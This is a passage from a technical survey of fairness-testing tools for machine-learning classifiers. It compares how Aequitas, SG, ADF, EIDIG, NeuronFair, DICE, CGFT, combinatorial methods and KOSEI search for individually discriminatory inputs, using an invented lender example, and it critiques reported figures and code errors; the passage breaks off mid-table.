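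On average, the fully-directed version took 83% less time than random sampling to generate 10,000 discriminatory inputs. Something besides the hit rate must have affected the run times. For the neural network, the hit rate rose by a factor of 8.4 and the time fell by a factor of 30, while for the SVM the factors were 6.8 and 3.3. Udeshi and colleagues recommend the random version to testers with little computing power because the directed versions do more work per unit of time, but the fully-directed version reached 10,000 discriminatory inputs sooner than the random version on every classifier.

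Some of the paper's numbers cannot all be right. It gives the size of the input domain as 10⁶. For Fair SVM, the fully-directed search generated 357,375 inputs, of which 70.32%, or about 251,000, were discriminatory. But the paper also estimates that 3.86% of Fair SVM's domain is discriminatory, which for a domain of a million makes only 38,600. The SVM, with a prevalence of 0.18% to 0.33%, would have at most a few thousand, yet the paper gives a time for generating 10,000. Either the counts include many repeats or the domain is larger than the paper says. The published code counts each input once, so the domain size is the likelier mistake. If the experiments counted in the same way, the domain must have at least 6.5 million inputs. (The paper also lists exactly 218,727 generated inputs for both the neural network and the random forest under the random version, which looks like a copying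 error.)

### The supply of seeds

The local search can start only after the global search has found at least one discriminatory input to use as a seed. With 1,000 random draws and the SVM's prevalence of 0.18%, the expected number of seeds is 1.8, and there is a 16% chance of finding none, in which case the tool would stop without starting the local search.

*Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances* (2022) reports the effect of replacing Aequitas's random starting inputs with ones chosen by its own method, I&D. The global phase found 87 discriminatory inputs on average, up from 6, and the local phase found 1,967, up from 266. Each seed led to fewer local finds, about 23 compared with 44, perhaps because walks from similar seeds kept reaching the same inputs. The total still rose more than sevenfold with no change to the local search,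 which suggests that the random global phase was limiting Aequitas.

Gains in the local phase depend on the model as well as the number of seeds. In the same experiments, I&D added 87 global finds for logistic regression and 89 for a support vector classifier, but in the local phase it added 2,359 and 1,190 respectively.

### The published code

Udeshi and colleagues released their code, and it differs from the pseudocode in ways that affect how to read the results. It runs both phases through basin-hopping, an optimisation routine in SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing. Chemists developed basin-hopping to find the lowest-energy arrangements of clusters of atoms. As SciPy's documentation describes it, the routine repeats a cycle: it makes a random change, slides downhill to the nearest low point, and then decides whether to accept the new position or return to the old one. It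 always accepts an improvement. It accepts a worse position with probability

exp(−(new value − old value) / T)

where T, the "temperature", is 1 unless the user changes it.

This makes no difference in the global phase, because the code ignores the current position and draws a new input each time. It does change the walk in the local phase. The semi-directed file assigns a value of 0 to a discriminatory input and 1 to any other. A step that leaves a discriminatory region therefore worsens the value by 1, and the routine accepts it with a probability of only 37% (e⁻¹). Otherwise the walk returns to the discriminatory input it came from, whereas Algorithm 2 keeps every step.

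For the invented lender, with even probabilities for attributes and directions, the walk in Algorithm 2 would in the long run spend 19% of its time on discriminatory combinations. With the acceptance rule in the semi-directed file, it would spend 39% of its time on them.

The downhill slide, however, achieves nothing. The minimiser looks for the downhill direction by changing each attribute by a tiny fraction and checking whether the value changes. But the code rounds every attribute down to a whole number before it runs the classifier, so these changes have no effect and the minimiser stops where it began. It still runs the classifier more than a dozen times on the same pair of inputs at every step.

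The semi-directed file counts a pair as discriminatory only if the difference in outputs is strictly greater than the threshold, which confirms that the "≥ 0" in the paper's account of the experiments was a slip. The file also keeps each value within its bounds, which Algorithm 2 does not do. It lets the search pick gender as the attribute to perturb, which wastes about one step in thirteen because the test tries both genders anyway.

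The corresponding file for the fully-directed version, *Aequitas Fully Directed Sklearn*, appears to contain a more serious error. It calculates the absolute value of the sum of the two outputs instead of their difference. With classes of +1 and −1, the result is 0 if the two versions of an input get different decisions and 2 if they get the same one. According to a comment in the code, this works better for binary classification. It is a sensible value for basin-hopping to minimise, because discriminatory inputs get the lowest score. But the code also uses it to judge whether a step succeeded, and counts any value other than 0 as success. The file thus raises the probability of attributes and directions that lead to equal treatment, and lowers the probability of those that lead to discrimination. It also lowers an attribute's probability after a step it counts as a failure, which Algorithm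 4 never does.

If Udeshi and colleagues ran this file in their experiments, the fully-directed version beat the semi-directed one even though it was learning the wrong thing. Two other differences between the files could explain this. The fully-directed file makes 2,000 global draws instead of 1,000, so it finds about twice as many seeds. It also makes the value worse by 2 when the search leaves a discriminatory region, so basin-hopping accepts only 14% of such steps. For the invented lender, this second difference alone would raise the time spent on discriminatory combinations from 39% to 63%, even without learning. Udeshi and colleagues may equally have run a different version of the code. Either way, their results are good evidence that searching near a discriminatory input already found beats random sampling, but much weaker evidence that learning which attributes to change adds anything.

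Later comparisons used a similar budget. For example, *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (2021) introduced a rival tool for neural networks and gave both tools 1,000 global samples, then 1,000 local samples for each discriminatory input found. On the smaller credit data, it gave them 600 global samples. A run with 1,000 global samples can test up to 1,001,000 inputs, but only if every global sample is discriminatory. A tool with a better global phase therefore gets more local samples and better starting points for them.

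## Search guided by explanations and gradients, 2019 to 2023

Aequitas applies the same learned probabilities to every input. The best-known tools of the next few years kept its two phases but based each step on the model's behaviour at the current input. One, SG, fits a simple explanation to the model's predictions. The others (ADF, EIDIG, NeuronFair and DICE) test neural networks and use their gradients.

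### SG: reversing the conditions behind a decision

IBM researchers in India developed SG, short for symbolic generation. Agarwal, Lohia and colleagues first described it in *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models* (2018), and *Black box fairness testing of machine learning models* (2019) is the conference version. SG borrows from symbolic execution, a way of testing ordinary programs that records the result of each "if" during a run. Suppose a run with x = 2 and y = 3 passes the test x + y > 0 and fails x − y > 0. A constraint solver, which finds values that meet a set of conditions, can then look for an input that passes both. It might return x = 3 and y = 2, which takes the program down a path the first run missed.

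A neural network has no such branches to record, so SG creates some with LIME, a tool for explaining single decisions. LIME generates variations of an input, runs the classifier on them and fits a simple surrogate model to the answers. In SG the surrogate is a small decision tree. The conditions between its root and the leaf that contains the input serve as the path, and each condition has a confidence score. The search then works as follows:

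1. Divide the training data into four clusters and queue records from each cluster in turn.
2. Take the next input from the queue, flip it, and record it if the decision changes.
3. Fit a decision tree around the input and list the conditions on its path.
4. If the input is discriminatory, search locally. Reverse one condition on a non-protected attribute, choosing only conditions with a confidence below 0.2, and keep all the others. The solver then finds an input that meets the new set.
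5. Search globally as well. Go down the path from the root and reverse each condition in turn, keeping those above it and dropping those below. Stop at the first condition with a confidence below 0.3.
6. Queue the new inputs, with local ones ahead of training records and global ones last. Return to step 2.

The aim of a local search is to keep the decisions unchanged, and reversing a low-confidence condition should do that. Reversing a high-confidence condition should instead lead to a different part of the input domain.

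Suppose the invented lender refuses an applicant with income 6, savings 4, region 3 and group 0, and the tree gives the path "income at most 7, savings at most 5, region at most 8", with low confidence in the last condition. The global search would look for an applicant with an income of at least 8, and then for one with an income of at most 7 and savings of at least 6. The local search would keep the limits on income and savings but require region 9 or 10. An applicant with income 6 and savings 4 would be discriminatory, but one with income 1 and savings 1 would not, though both are within those limits. Only 5 of the 35 permitted pairs of income and savings (14%) add up to 10 or 11, the totals at which the lender discriminates, compared with 19% for a random draw. The path describes where the lender refuses members of group 0, not where it treats the groups differently, so a loose tree can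 mislead the local search. *Latent Imitator* (2023) makes the related criticism that a weak explanation limits what SG can generate.

SG still did well in its first experiment. Agarwal and colleagues trained logistic regression models, which decide by a weighted sum of the attributes, on eight datasets. They compared SG with Themis in twelve experiments of about 1,000 inputs each, after removing duplicates from Themis's output. SG's hit rate averaged 30.3%, compared with 6.4% for Themis, and ranged from 80% on car rental data to zero on fraud data, where Themis found three discriminatory inputs.

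The local search contributed most to the hit rate. When Agarwal and colleagues switched it off on four of the benchmarks, the hit rate fell by a factor of about four or five on three and barely changed on the fourth. The global search, the part closest to symbolic execution, hardly ran because its inputs had the lowest priority, and it contributed no inputs in ten of the twelve experiments. Most of the diversity came from the training data, which was also a good source of seeds. In a separate test on four benchmarks, 25% of training records were discriminatory, compared with 12% of random inputs.

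### ADF: pushing a pair towards the boundary

*White-box fairness testing through adversarial sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced ADF, the Adversarial Discrimination Finder. ADF adapts a gradient-based method of making adversarial inputs. It starts with two versions of a person that differ only in protected attributes, and looks for a change that alters the classifier's output for only one of them.

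The global search starts from a training record x and repeats these steps up to ten times:

1. Flip x. If the decision changes, keep x as a seed and stop.
2. Otherwise, among all versions of x with other protected values, choose the version x′ whose output differs most from that of x.
3. Compute the gradients g and g′ of the network's loss at x and x′. The loss measures how far the output is from the given label, so moving in the direction of its gradient pushes the network away from that label.
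4. For each non-protected attribute a, set the direction dₐ to the sign of gₐ if gₐ and g′ₐ have the same sign, and to 0 if they don't.
5. Move every attribute by one step in its direction, and bring any value outside its permitted range back to the nearest limit.

The invented lender's rule jumps from refusal to approval, so it has no useful gradient. But a neural network that had learned the rule could return a score that rises smoothly with the applicant's total. It would refuse an applicant with income 3 and savings 4 in either group. Raising income or savings would bring the applicant's versions in both groups closer to approval, so ADF raises both attributes by one at each step. Their sum goes from 7 to 9 and then to 11, where the two groups get different decisions. The same procedure would bring any applicant into the discriminatory band within five moves, because the sum changes by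 two at a time and the band is two points wide. With a bonus of one point, the band would be one point wide, and the search would jump over it from half of all starting points.

*Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*, the extended version of the ADF paper, justifies step 4 by arguing that these moves can enlarge the difference between the two outputs. Matching signs don't guarantee that, since a higher income could raise both scores equally. But the moves do bring both versions closer to the boundary, where even a small difference can put them on opposite sides.

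The local search makes the opposite choice. Its starting pair already gets different decisions, and a step that barely affects either output should preserve the difference. ADF therefore picks attribute a with a probability proportional to

1 / (|gₐ| + |g′ₐ|)

and moves it up or down at random. In the paper's worked example, a census record describes a man who works 40 hours a week and whose country of birth is missing, which the data code as 100. One global move changes his hours to 41 and three other attributes by a step each. It also changes his country to 39, the highest valid code, and flipping his gender now changes the decision. The local search then gives weekly hours a 61% chance of being the next attribute to change. Moving them back to 40 produces another discriminatory input.

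Such cases are easy to find because changing the hours by one barely affects the network's output, but like Aequitas's region steps they reveal little that is new. ADF even favours such steps. In a network that had learned the lender's rule, region would have a gradient close to zero, so nearly every local step would change region.

### Where the 25-fold gain came from

The ADF experiment used six-layer networks trained on the census, Bank Marketing and German Credit data. Its baselines were the fully-directed version of Aequitas and a new implementation of SG, whose code was not public. To compare local searches fairly, the researchers also ran all three from the same seeds, with 1,000 steps each. In the table, figures separated by slashes are for Aequitas, SG and ADF, in that order:

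| Data and protected attribute | Seeds from global search | Local finds per shared seed | Total finds, Aequitas | Total finds, ADF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, age | 101 / 291 / 658 | 216 / 422 / 598 | 6,045 | 256,980 |
| Census, race | 95 / 139 / 456 | 153 / 371 / 526 | 4,737 | 139,179 |
| Census, gender | 37 / 54 / 334 | 189 / 210 / 321 | 2,930 | 47,644 |
| Bank, age | 43 / 142 / 872 | 221 / 634 / 708 | 8,949 | 364,758 |
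| Credit, age | 175 / 247 / 594 | 448 / 600 / 750 | 38,479 | 233,664 |
| Credit, gender | 47 / 87 / 451 | 142 / 280 / 337 | 4,996 | 73,497 |

On average, ADF found 25 times as many discriminatory inputs as Aequitas, though its hit rate was only just over twice as high (40.9% compared with 18.2%). Most of the gain came from the global search, which produced about nine times as many seeds and so let ADF take far more local steps. ADF also had more chances to find seeds, because it can move each starting record up to ten times, while Aequitas tests each random draw once.

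ADF's advantage over SG was speed. In 500-second runs, ADF found 6.5 times as many discriminatory inputs as SG, with almost the same hit rate (42.8% against 41.5%). SG has to build an explanation and solve constraints for each input, which takes much longer than computing a gradient.

The extended paper also applies ADF to online comments, replacing words with others of similar meaning. ADF found 2.68 times as many discriminatory comments as random replacement did. However, the standard for similar meaning was loose, and the candidates to replace "Jews" included "Nazis".

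### EIDIG: fewer gradients and momentum

*Efficient White-Box Fairness Testing through Gradient Search* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2021) keeps ADF's two phases and makes them faster. Its tool, EIDIG, uses the gradient of the network's output instead of its loss, which saves part of the calculation. For a network that outputs a single score, this makes little difference to the gradient's direction, because the loss depends on the input only through that score.

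EIDIG's global search adds momentum. Instead of following only the latest gradient g, it follows a running total m, which it updates in each round as

m ← μ × m + g

where μ is a number below 1 that makes older gradients fade. A search that uses only the latest gradient can get stuck moving back and forth, or stall where the gradient is small. The running total can carry it past such places. In the local search, EIDIG reuses gradient information for several steps before computing it again, since a small step usually changes the gradient little.

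On average EIDIG found 19.11% more discriminatory inputs than the best earlier method, ADF, with a speedup of 121.49%, which makes it about 2.2 times as fast. (Retraining on the inputs it found also reduced measured discrimination by 80%.) Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *NeuronFair*, later ran both tools on eight combinations of data and protected attribute. Their figures give EIDIG an average lead of 29% in finds and 64% in speed. The comparison therefore supports both improvements, though with a smaller speedup. (The same count, 57,386, appears for EIDIG on census gender and for ADF on credit gender, so one of the two may be a copying error.)

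### NeuronFair and DICE

ADF and EIDIG can work poorly when a network is almost certain of its answer. The output then hardly responds to small changes, so the gradient shrinks towards zero and its signs become unreliable for guiding the search. NeuronFair takes its gradients from inside the network. It first flips the protected attributes of many ordinary records and measures how much each neuron's activation changes on average. It selects the layer that reacts most strongly and labels the neurons with the largest changes "biased neurons". Both search phases then follow gradients of a quantity computed from these neurons and a changing random selection of others, included for variety. Because the calculation starts in a middle layer, the gradient passes through fewer layers and is less likely to vanish.

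Zheng and colleagues tested NeuronFair on five tabular datasets, and it found more discriminatory inputs than the other methods on four of them. On the fifth, a reoffending dataset called COMPAS that has 400 columns in their encoding, NeuronFair found 11,232 and EIDIG found 13,451. Only 1.6% of the inputs NeuronFair generated for COMPAS were discriminatory, compared with 18.9% for Aequitas, but Aequitas found just 658. NeuronFair also works on face images, where "flipping" gender means altering pixels until a second network predicts a different gender.

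DICE changes what the search tries to maximise. A yes-or-no test of discrimination gives an optimiser little to work with. Monjezi, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced it with a measure in bits. DICE takes all versions of an input that differ only in protected attributes and groups those whose scores differ by no more than a tolerance, which was 0.025 in the experiments. If there are k groups, the input scores

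log₂ k

bits. With two sexes, two races and four age brackets, for example, an input has 16 versions. If all of them get similar scores, there is one group and the result is 0 bits. Four groups give 2 bits, and 16 groups give 4. An ordinary flip test with the same threshold would call both of the last two inputs discriminatory and leave it at that. Since the measure uses scores, an input can also reach several bits when every version gets the same final decision.

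The global search tries to increase the number of groups by splitting the largest one. It takes two versions of the input from that group and moves the input in directions that their gradients share. The local search uses a general-purpose optimiser to collect discriminatory inputs nearby. In an hour on the census network, DICE generated about 230,000 inputs, only six of which reached the highest level it found. A developer with limited time could start with those six.

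### Equal steps and equal time

Zheng and colleagues limited the number of starting points and steps, while Monjezi and colleagues gave each tool 15 minutes. Both tested networks trained on the census data with gender as the protected attribute:

| Tool | Finds with limited steps | Hit rate | Seconds per 1,000 finds | Finds in 15 minutes | Local hit rate | Seconds to first 1,000 finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
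| Aequitas | 1,995 | 8.4% | 346 | 10,400 | 10.3% | 88.5 |
| SG | – | – | 1,568 | – | – | – |
| ADF | 33,365 | 16.4% | 298 | 18,200 | 18.3% | 52.1 |
| EIDIG | 57,386 | 27.2% | 156 | – | – | – |
| NeuronFair | 122,370 | 28.2% | 122 | 21,600 | 19.5% | 38.8 |
| DICE | – | – | – | 79,000 | 74.0% | 9.8 |

ADF found 17 times as many discriminatory inputs as Aequitas when both had limited steps, but only 1.75 times as many when both had the same time. Across all 21 comparisons by Monjezi and colleagues, ADF found about twice as many as Aequitas on average, though on Bank Marketing Aequitas found more than either ADF or NeuronFair. In Zheng and colleagues' eight experiments, ADF took about half as long as Aequitas per 1,000 finds on average, and the ADF paper reports a similar gain in speed. Gradients therefore did improve the search, but the 25-fold result comes mostly from longer runs.

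DICE's lead was larger when both tools ran for the same amount of time, with 3.2 to 27.1 times as many discriminatory inputs found as Aequitas. It took longer to find its first one, averaging 1.46 seconds compared with 0.03 seconds for Aequitas. Neither delay matters much in practice, but a tester who only wants to know whether a network discriminates at all gains nothing from DICE's more elaborate search.

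### What access to the network buys

A tester with access to a network's weights can use backpropagation to compute the gradient for every attribute in a single backward pass, which takes little more computation than a prediction. Access also lets DICE diagnose discrimination by switching individual neurons on or off to see which ones affect it. Switching off one neuron in the census network reduced the average number of groups from 22.7 to 18.2, while accuracy fell from 88% to 85%.

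Gradient-guided search does not work on decision trees. A tree's output stays the same until an attribute crosses one of its thresholds, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. ADF's global search would never move, and its local formula would divide by zero. Random forests have the same problem because they consist of trees. Gradient-guided tools therefore cannot test three of the six classifiers on which Udeshi and colleagues tested Aequitas. SG can, as can later black-box tools such as ExpGA and AFT.

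If a tester can only send queries to a neural network, backpropagation is unavailable, but the gradient can be estimated. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MAFT*, do this by raising one attribute at a time by a small amount h and measuring how the score changes:

gᵢ ≈ (f(x + h in attribute i) − f(x)) / h

An input with n attributes needs n + 1 predictions, which the tool can submit in one batch. MAFT otherwise follows EIDIG's procedure and performed almost as well on seven datasets. It also found about 14.7 times as many discriminatory inputs as Aequitas. Most of the benefit of white-box access thus comes from the gradient, which a tester can also estimate without seeing the weights. But the model must return a score and accept fractional values. If a lender's website reports only approval or refusal, a tiny change to the application will almost never change the answer, and the estimated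 gradient will be zero.

Recent papers tend to group these tools by the access they need rather than by performance. *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) lists Aequitas and SG as black-box methods and ADF, NeuronFair and DICE as white-box ones, and criticises the white-box group for often generating unnatural inputs. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari (2026), in *FairLint-DL*, divide the tools in nearly the same way. They class EIDIG and MAFT as white-box, although Wang and colleagues designed MAFT to work without access to the network's internals. They don't run any of the older tools against each other.

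FairLint-DL, a code editor extension, still uses gradients to search for discrimination. It trains its own small network on the user's data and searches that network, so it needs no access to the model in use. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari acknowledge that the results describe this substitute network, and another model trained on the same data might behave differently.

They also report a version of DICE's measure. Unlike DICE's, their published formula averages the network's predictions over all versions of a person and measures how uncertain that average is. It would give 0.97 bits for a network that gave every version a 60% chance of good credit, even though flipping made no difference. On German Credit the tool classed all 200 test records as discriminatory, yet the lowest score among a person's versions averaged 94% of the highest. The 100% figure therefore reflects the network's uncertainty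 more than how it treats men and women or people of different ages.

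## CGFT: covering combinations instead of sampling at random, 2021

Gradients can guide each step of a search. In *Coverage-Guided Fairness Testing*, Perez Morales, Kitamura and Takada (2021) instead changed where a black-box search starts and kept its steps the same. They criticized random testing for finding different discrimination on each run, which means every run misses some. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* similarly criticizes Themis and Aequitas because random sampling can miss many combinations of non-protected values where discrimination may exist.

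If two runs disagree, at least one has missed something, but if they agree, both may have missed the same inputs. For example, fixing the starting value of Aequitas's random number generator would make it return the same list every time without finding anything new. Coverage-Guided Fairness Testing (CGFT) therefore also spreads its starting inputs evenly over combinations of attribute values, a method borrowed from combinatorial testing, which engineers already used on ordinary software.

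### Covering every pair of values

Suppose a program has three settings, each on or off. Testing every combination takes eight runs, but four are enough to try every pair of values:

| Test | Setting A | Setting B | Setting C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of on and off. Test 4 will reveal a failure that occurs whenever A is on and C is off, but none of the tests will reveal one that occurs only when all three settings are on.

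A test set has t-way coverage if, for every choice of t attributes, every combination of their values appears in at least one test. 2-way coverage is also called pairwise coverage. A table of tests with t-way coverage is called a covering array, usually written CA(N; t, k, v) for N tests of k attributes with v values each. The table above is a CA(4; 2, 3, 2).

A 2019 tutorial from NIST, the US standards institute, contrasts covering arrays with orthogonal arrays, in which every combination appears the same number of times. A covering array exists for every set of attributes, including those with no suitable orthogonal array, and the smallest one is never larger than an orthogonal array for the same attributes.

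Engineers usually keep t small because most software failures involve only a few values. In a web server described in LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing*, about 40% of failures required only one particular value, such as an overlong file name. Another 30% required two values together, and almost 90% required three or fewer.

### How the number of tests grows

Ten on/off settings have 1,024 combinations. *FairSense* (2025), which uses covering arrays to choose settings for simulations of long-term fairness, gives 12 as the number of tests that cover every pair, but six are enough. In the first test, every setting is off. Each setting is then on in exactly three of the other five tests. There are ten ways to choose three tests out of five, so each setting can have a different three. Any two settings are on together at least once, because two groups of three tests out of five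 must overlap. Each is also on at least once without the other, because the groups differ.

Extra attributes add few tests, because with t and the number of values per attribute fixed, the smallest array grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of attributes. *Combinatorial Testing* gives the example of 20 attributes with five values each, which have over 95 trillion combinations but need as few as 45 pairwise tests.

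Extra values and a higher t are far more expensive. Any t attributes with v values each have vᵗ combinations, and a single test contains only one of them, so the set needs at least vᵗ tests:

| Values per attribute | Minimum for t = 2 | Minimum for t = 3 | Minimum for t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 25 | 125 | 625 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

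If the attributes have different numbers of values, the minimum is the product of the t largest numbers. Two attributes with 100 values each have 10,000 pairs, so a budget of 1,000 global samples, typical for Aequitas, could not cover them all. Mamman, Imam and colleagues warn of this combinatorial explosion in their overview of the field, *Search-Based Fairness Testing* (2023).

### Where the covering set goes in Aequitas

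CGFT replaces the random draws in Aequitas's global search with inputs from a t-way test set generated in advance. It leaves the flip test and the local search unchanged.

Patel, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2022), in *A Combinatorial Approach to Fairness Testing of Machine Learning Models*, add that CGFT controls the number of tests with an algorithm that produces a mixed-strength set, one with more than one value of t. This presumably helps testers stay within a limit on the number of tests. For the invented lender, with ten values for each of three attributes, covering every pair takes at least 100 tests and covering every triple takes at least 1,000, and a tester may want a number in between.

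CGFT only partly solves the problem of varying results, because its local search still picks attributes and directions at random. Two runs that start from the same seeds can therefore produce different lists.

### The lender in 100 tests

A pairwise set for the lender can have as few as 100 tests, the minimum. It has one test for each pair of income and savings, and the region is the last digit of their sum, with 0 standing for region 10. For example, an applicant with income 6 and savings 7 goes in region 3. For any income, the ten savings values produce ten different last digits, so each income occurs once with each region. The same is true of savings.

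Each of the 19 discriminatory pairs, whose values add up to 10 or 11, appears once, so the set contains 19 discriminatory inputs. Any other pairwise set of 100 tests would also contain 19. A hundred random draws contain 19 on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.19 × 0.81), or about 4.

| | Pairwise set of 100 | 100 random draws |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory inputs | 19 | 19 on average, usually 11 to 27 |
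| Different income and savings pairs tested | 100 | 63 on average |
| Discriminatory pairs tested, out of 19 | 19 | 12 on average |

The hit rate is 19% with either method. The covering set does better because it doesn't repeat any income and savings pair, whereas random draws test some pairs several times and miss about 37. Random sampling would take 519 draws on average to test every pair.

A covering set doesn't raise the average hit rate for other classifiers either. If a tester randomly assigns the attribute values to the symbols in the array, each test on its own is as likely to be discriminatory as a random draw. The set can still reduce the risk that a run finds hardly any seeds, if the discrimination depends on few attributes.

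### When pairs are not enough

Suppose the lender gives its two-point bonus only in region 7. Whether the flip changes the decision now depends on income, savings and region together, and 19 of the 1,000 combinations are discriminatory. In the pairwise set above, the income and savings of every applicant in region 7 add up to 7 or 17, so the set contains no discriminatory inputs. If the bonus applied only in region 1, the same set would contain ten of them.

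Repeatability is a disadvantage here, because running the same covering set again would miss the discrimination again. A hundred random draws have an 85% chance of including at least one discriminatory input, and a second random sample would have the same chance. Three-way coverage would guarantee finding the discrimination, but with only three non-protected attributes that means testing all 1,000 combinations.

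Pairwise coverage is guaranteed to find discrimination only if some pair of non-protected values makes the flip change the decision, whatever the other values are. If it takes three values, the tests must cover triples (t = 3), and so on. Many classifiers don't discriminate in this way. Logistic regression, for instance, adds up a contribution from every attribute, and the flip changes the decision only when the total is close to the threshold. With a dozen attributes, two or three values rarely determine whether it is.

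A variant of the lender shows how badly this can go. Replace region with years in the current job, also from 1 to 10, and approve the loan when

income + savings + years + group ≥ 18

Group 1 now gets one extra point, so the flip changes the decision when the other three numbers add up to 17. That happens in 75 of the 1,000 combinations. In the pairwise set, years would be the last digit of income plus savings, so the total of all three is always even and never 17. The set therefore contains no discriminatory inputs, while 100 random draws would almost certainly include one. Another pairwise set might include some, but pairwise coverage doesn't guarantee it.

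The evidence from software failures is a weak reason to expect a small t to be enough for classifiers. It applies best to shallow decision trees, because each decision depends only on the attributes along one short path.

### The reported improvement

Perez Morales et al. evaluated CGFT on two datasets, with three models for each. In their abstract, they report that CGFT found more discrimination than previous work, but give no counts and no value of t. In the abstract of their 2022 technical report, *Fairness Testing of Machine Learning Software through a Combinatorial Approach*, they name Aequitas as the baseline and again report an improvement without a figure. Mamman et al. and Patel et al. describe the method but quote no results for it.

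An improvement is plausible. Starting inputs that are further apart could make the local walks overlap less and so collect more distinct inputs. CGFT may also have tested more inputs. A larger share of discriminatory starting inputs is probably not the reason. Separate counts for the two phases, with equal budgets, would distinguish between these explanations.

Chen and colleagues leave CGFT out of their survey's table of techniques but include VBT-CT, in which Kitamura and others later combined t-way coverage with a constraint solver.

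### Patel and colleagues: bins and constraints

Patel and colleagues also use combinatorial testing, but without a local search. Their team includes all three authors of NIST's guide to the technique, *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010). The method has four steps:

1. List the values of each attribute. Categories keep all their values. Numeric attributes with more than eight values are cut into at most eight intervals, or bins, by a small decision tree that tries to separate the two classes.
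2. Run Apriori, an algorithm that looks for values that tend to occur together, on the training data. Use the ten best rules it finds as constraints.
3. Generate a pairwise test set that obeys the constraints, then replace each bin with a random value from inside it.
4. Run the classifier on each test and look for a version with other protected values that gets a different decision.

The paper's worked example is a college admissions model with three genders, four races, ten states and eight score bins. These make 960 combinations, but 80 tests cover all pairs of values. One mined rule is that applicants from California score at least 70. The model admits a white man from California with a score of 92 and rejects a black woman from California with the same score.

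Binning reduces the number of tests but weakens the guarantee, because the tests cover pairs of bins instead of pairs of values. If the original lender's three attributes each had two bins, 1 to 5 and 6 to 10, four tests would cover every pair of bins. They would have a 61% chance of including a discriminatory input, barely more than the 57% for four random draws. Picking a random value from each bin also brings back some of the variation between runs that CGFT was meant to remove.

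The constraints are meant to keep the tests realistic, and Patel and colleagues see them as an advantage over CGFT, which has none. But such rules describe what is common in the training data, so they can exclude cases that are possible. A Californian with a score of 60 may well exist, but the admissions tests would never include one.

Patel and colleagues tested four models on each of three datasets. Their protected attributes were sex and race for the census and COMPAS data, and sex and age for German Credit. The table gives the number of tests for which they found a flip that changed the decision, with the hit rate in brackets:

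| Data | Tests | Logistic regression | Random forest | Support vector machine | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 676 | 58 (8.6%) | 25 (3.7%) | 23 (3.4%) | 11 (1.6%) |
| German Credit | 81 | 5 (6.2%) | 10 (12.3%) | 9 (11.1%) | 26 (32.1%) |
| COMPAS | 64 | 27 (42.2%) | 37 (57.8%) | 24 (37.5%) | 4 (6.3%) |

Every model had some discriminatory inputs, so small pairwise sets can reveal discrimination in several kinds of classifier. The experiment had no random baseline, so it is unknown whether they do this better than random sampling. Patel and colleagues note that they needed relatively few tests compared with SG, but a random tester could also stop after 81 tests. They left a detailed comparison with SG and CGFT for later work.

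The columns of the table are not fully comparable. For three of the models, Patel and colleagues searched for the flip with DiCE, a tool that explains decisions by finding small changes to the input that would reverse them. (It is unrelated to DICE, the gradient-guided tester.) On the neural network, DiCE took about two minutes per test, or 22.5 hours for the census data, so for that model they wrote a script that tried every version. If DiCE sometimes missed a version that changed the decision, the counts for the other three models are too low.

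The flip that changed the decision altered both sex and race in 31 of 58 cases for logistic regression on the census data, and both sex and age in 12 of 26 cases for the neural network on German Credit. A tester who flips only one attribute at a time could miss these cases, although DiCE may sometimes have changed two attributes where one would have been enough.

Patel and colleagues also compared which tests exposed each model. No test exposed all four models on the census or German Credit data, and only four did on COMPAS. They take this small overlap as a sign that the tests detect bias from the learning algorithm as well as from the data. The numbers don't support much of a conclusion. On the first two datasets, so few tests exposed any bias that independent results would also have produced almost no overlap. On COMPAS, only four tests exposed the neural network, and all four also exposed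 the other three models, so the overlap was as large as it could be.

A later method from some of the same researchers doesn't use mined rules. In *Fairness Testing of Machine Learning Models using Combinatorial Testing in Latent Space*, Dahal, Shree and colleagues (2025) use a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record into a few numbers and can rebuild a record from such numbers. They generate t-way tests over the compressed numbers and test the classifier on the rebuilt records. These records should resemble the training data, but covering every pair of compressed numbers doesn't ensure that every pair of, say, age and occupation appears in a test.

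## KOSEI: perturbing every attribute in turn, 2022

CGFT spreads out the starting points but keeps Aequitas's probabilistic local search. Two of CGFT's three authors, Takashi Kitamura and Shingo Takada, then worked with Shinya Sano on KOSEI, a tool whose local search perturbs every non-protected attribute in turn instead of picking one by probability. *An Efficient Discrimination Discovery Method for Fairness Testing* (2022) introduced KOSEI. dblp's *34th SEKE 2022* (2022) lists the six-page paper in the session on software testing.

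### The procedure

According to Chen and colleagues, KOSEI perturbs all the non-protected attributes individually and lets the user limit the number of iterations. Mamman and colleagues call this sequential perturbation. If KOSEI keeps Aequitas's steps of one in each direction, its local search works like this:

1. Take a discriminatory input from the global search as the seed.
2. Lower the first non-protected attribute by one, and flip the result to see whether the decision changes.
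3. Go back to the seed, raise the same attribute by one and test again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other non-protected attributes.
5. Move on to the next seed after the last attribute, or earlier if the search reaches the user's limit.

The word "individually" suggests that each change starts from the seed, as in step 3, not from the result of the previous change. Chen and colleagues asked the researchers whose papers they surveyed to check the descriptions of their work, so their short description of KOSEI is probably accurate. But neither they nor Mamman and colleagues say whether KOSEI also searches around the new cases it finds, or in what order. They also don't specify whether an iteration is a single perturbation or a full round of them.

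### Six neighbours of one applicant

Flipping the group changes the invented lender's decision when income and savings add up to 10 or 11. A full pass around an applicant with income 5, savings 5 and region 5 consists of six tests:

| Change | Income, savings, region | Income + savings | Discriminatory |
|---|---|---|---|
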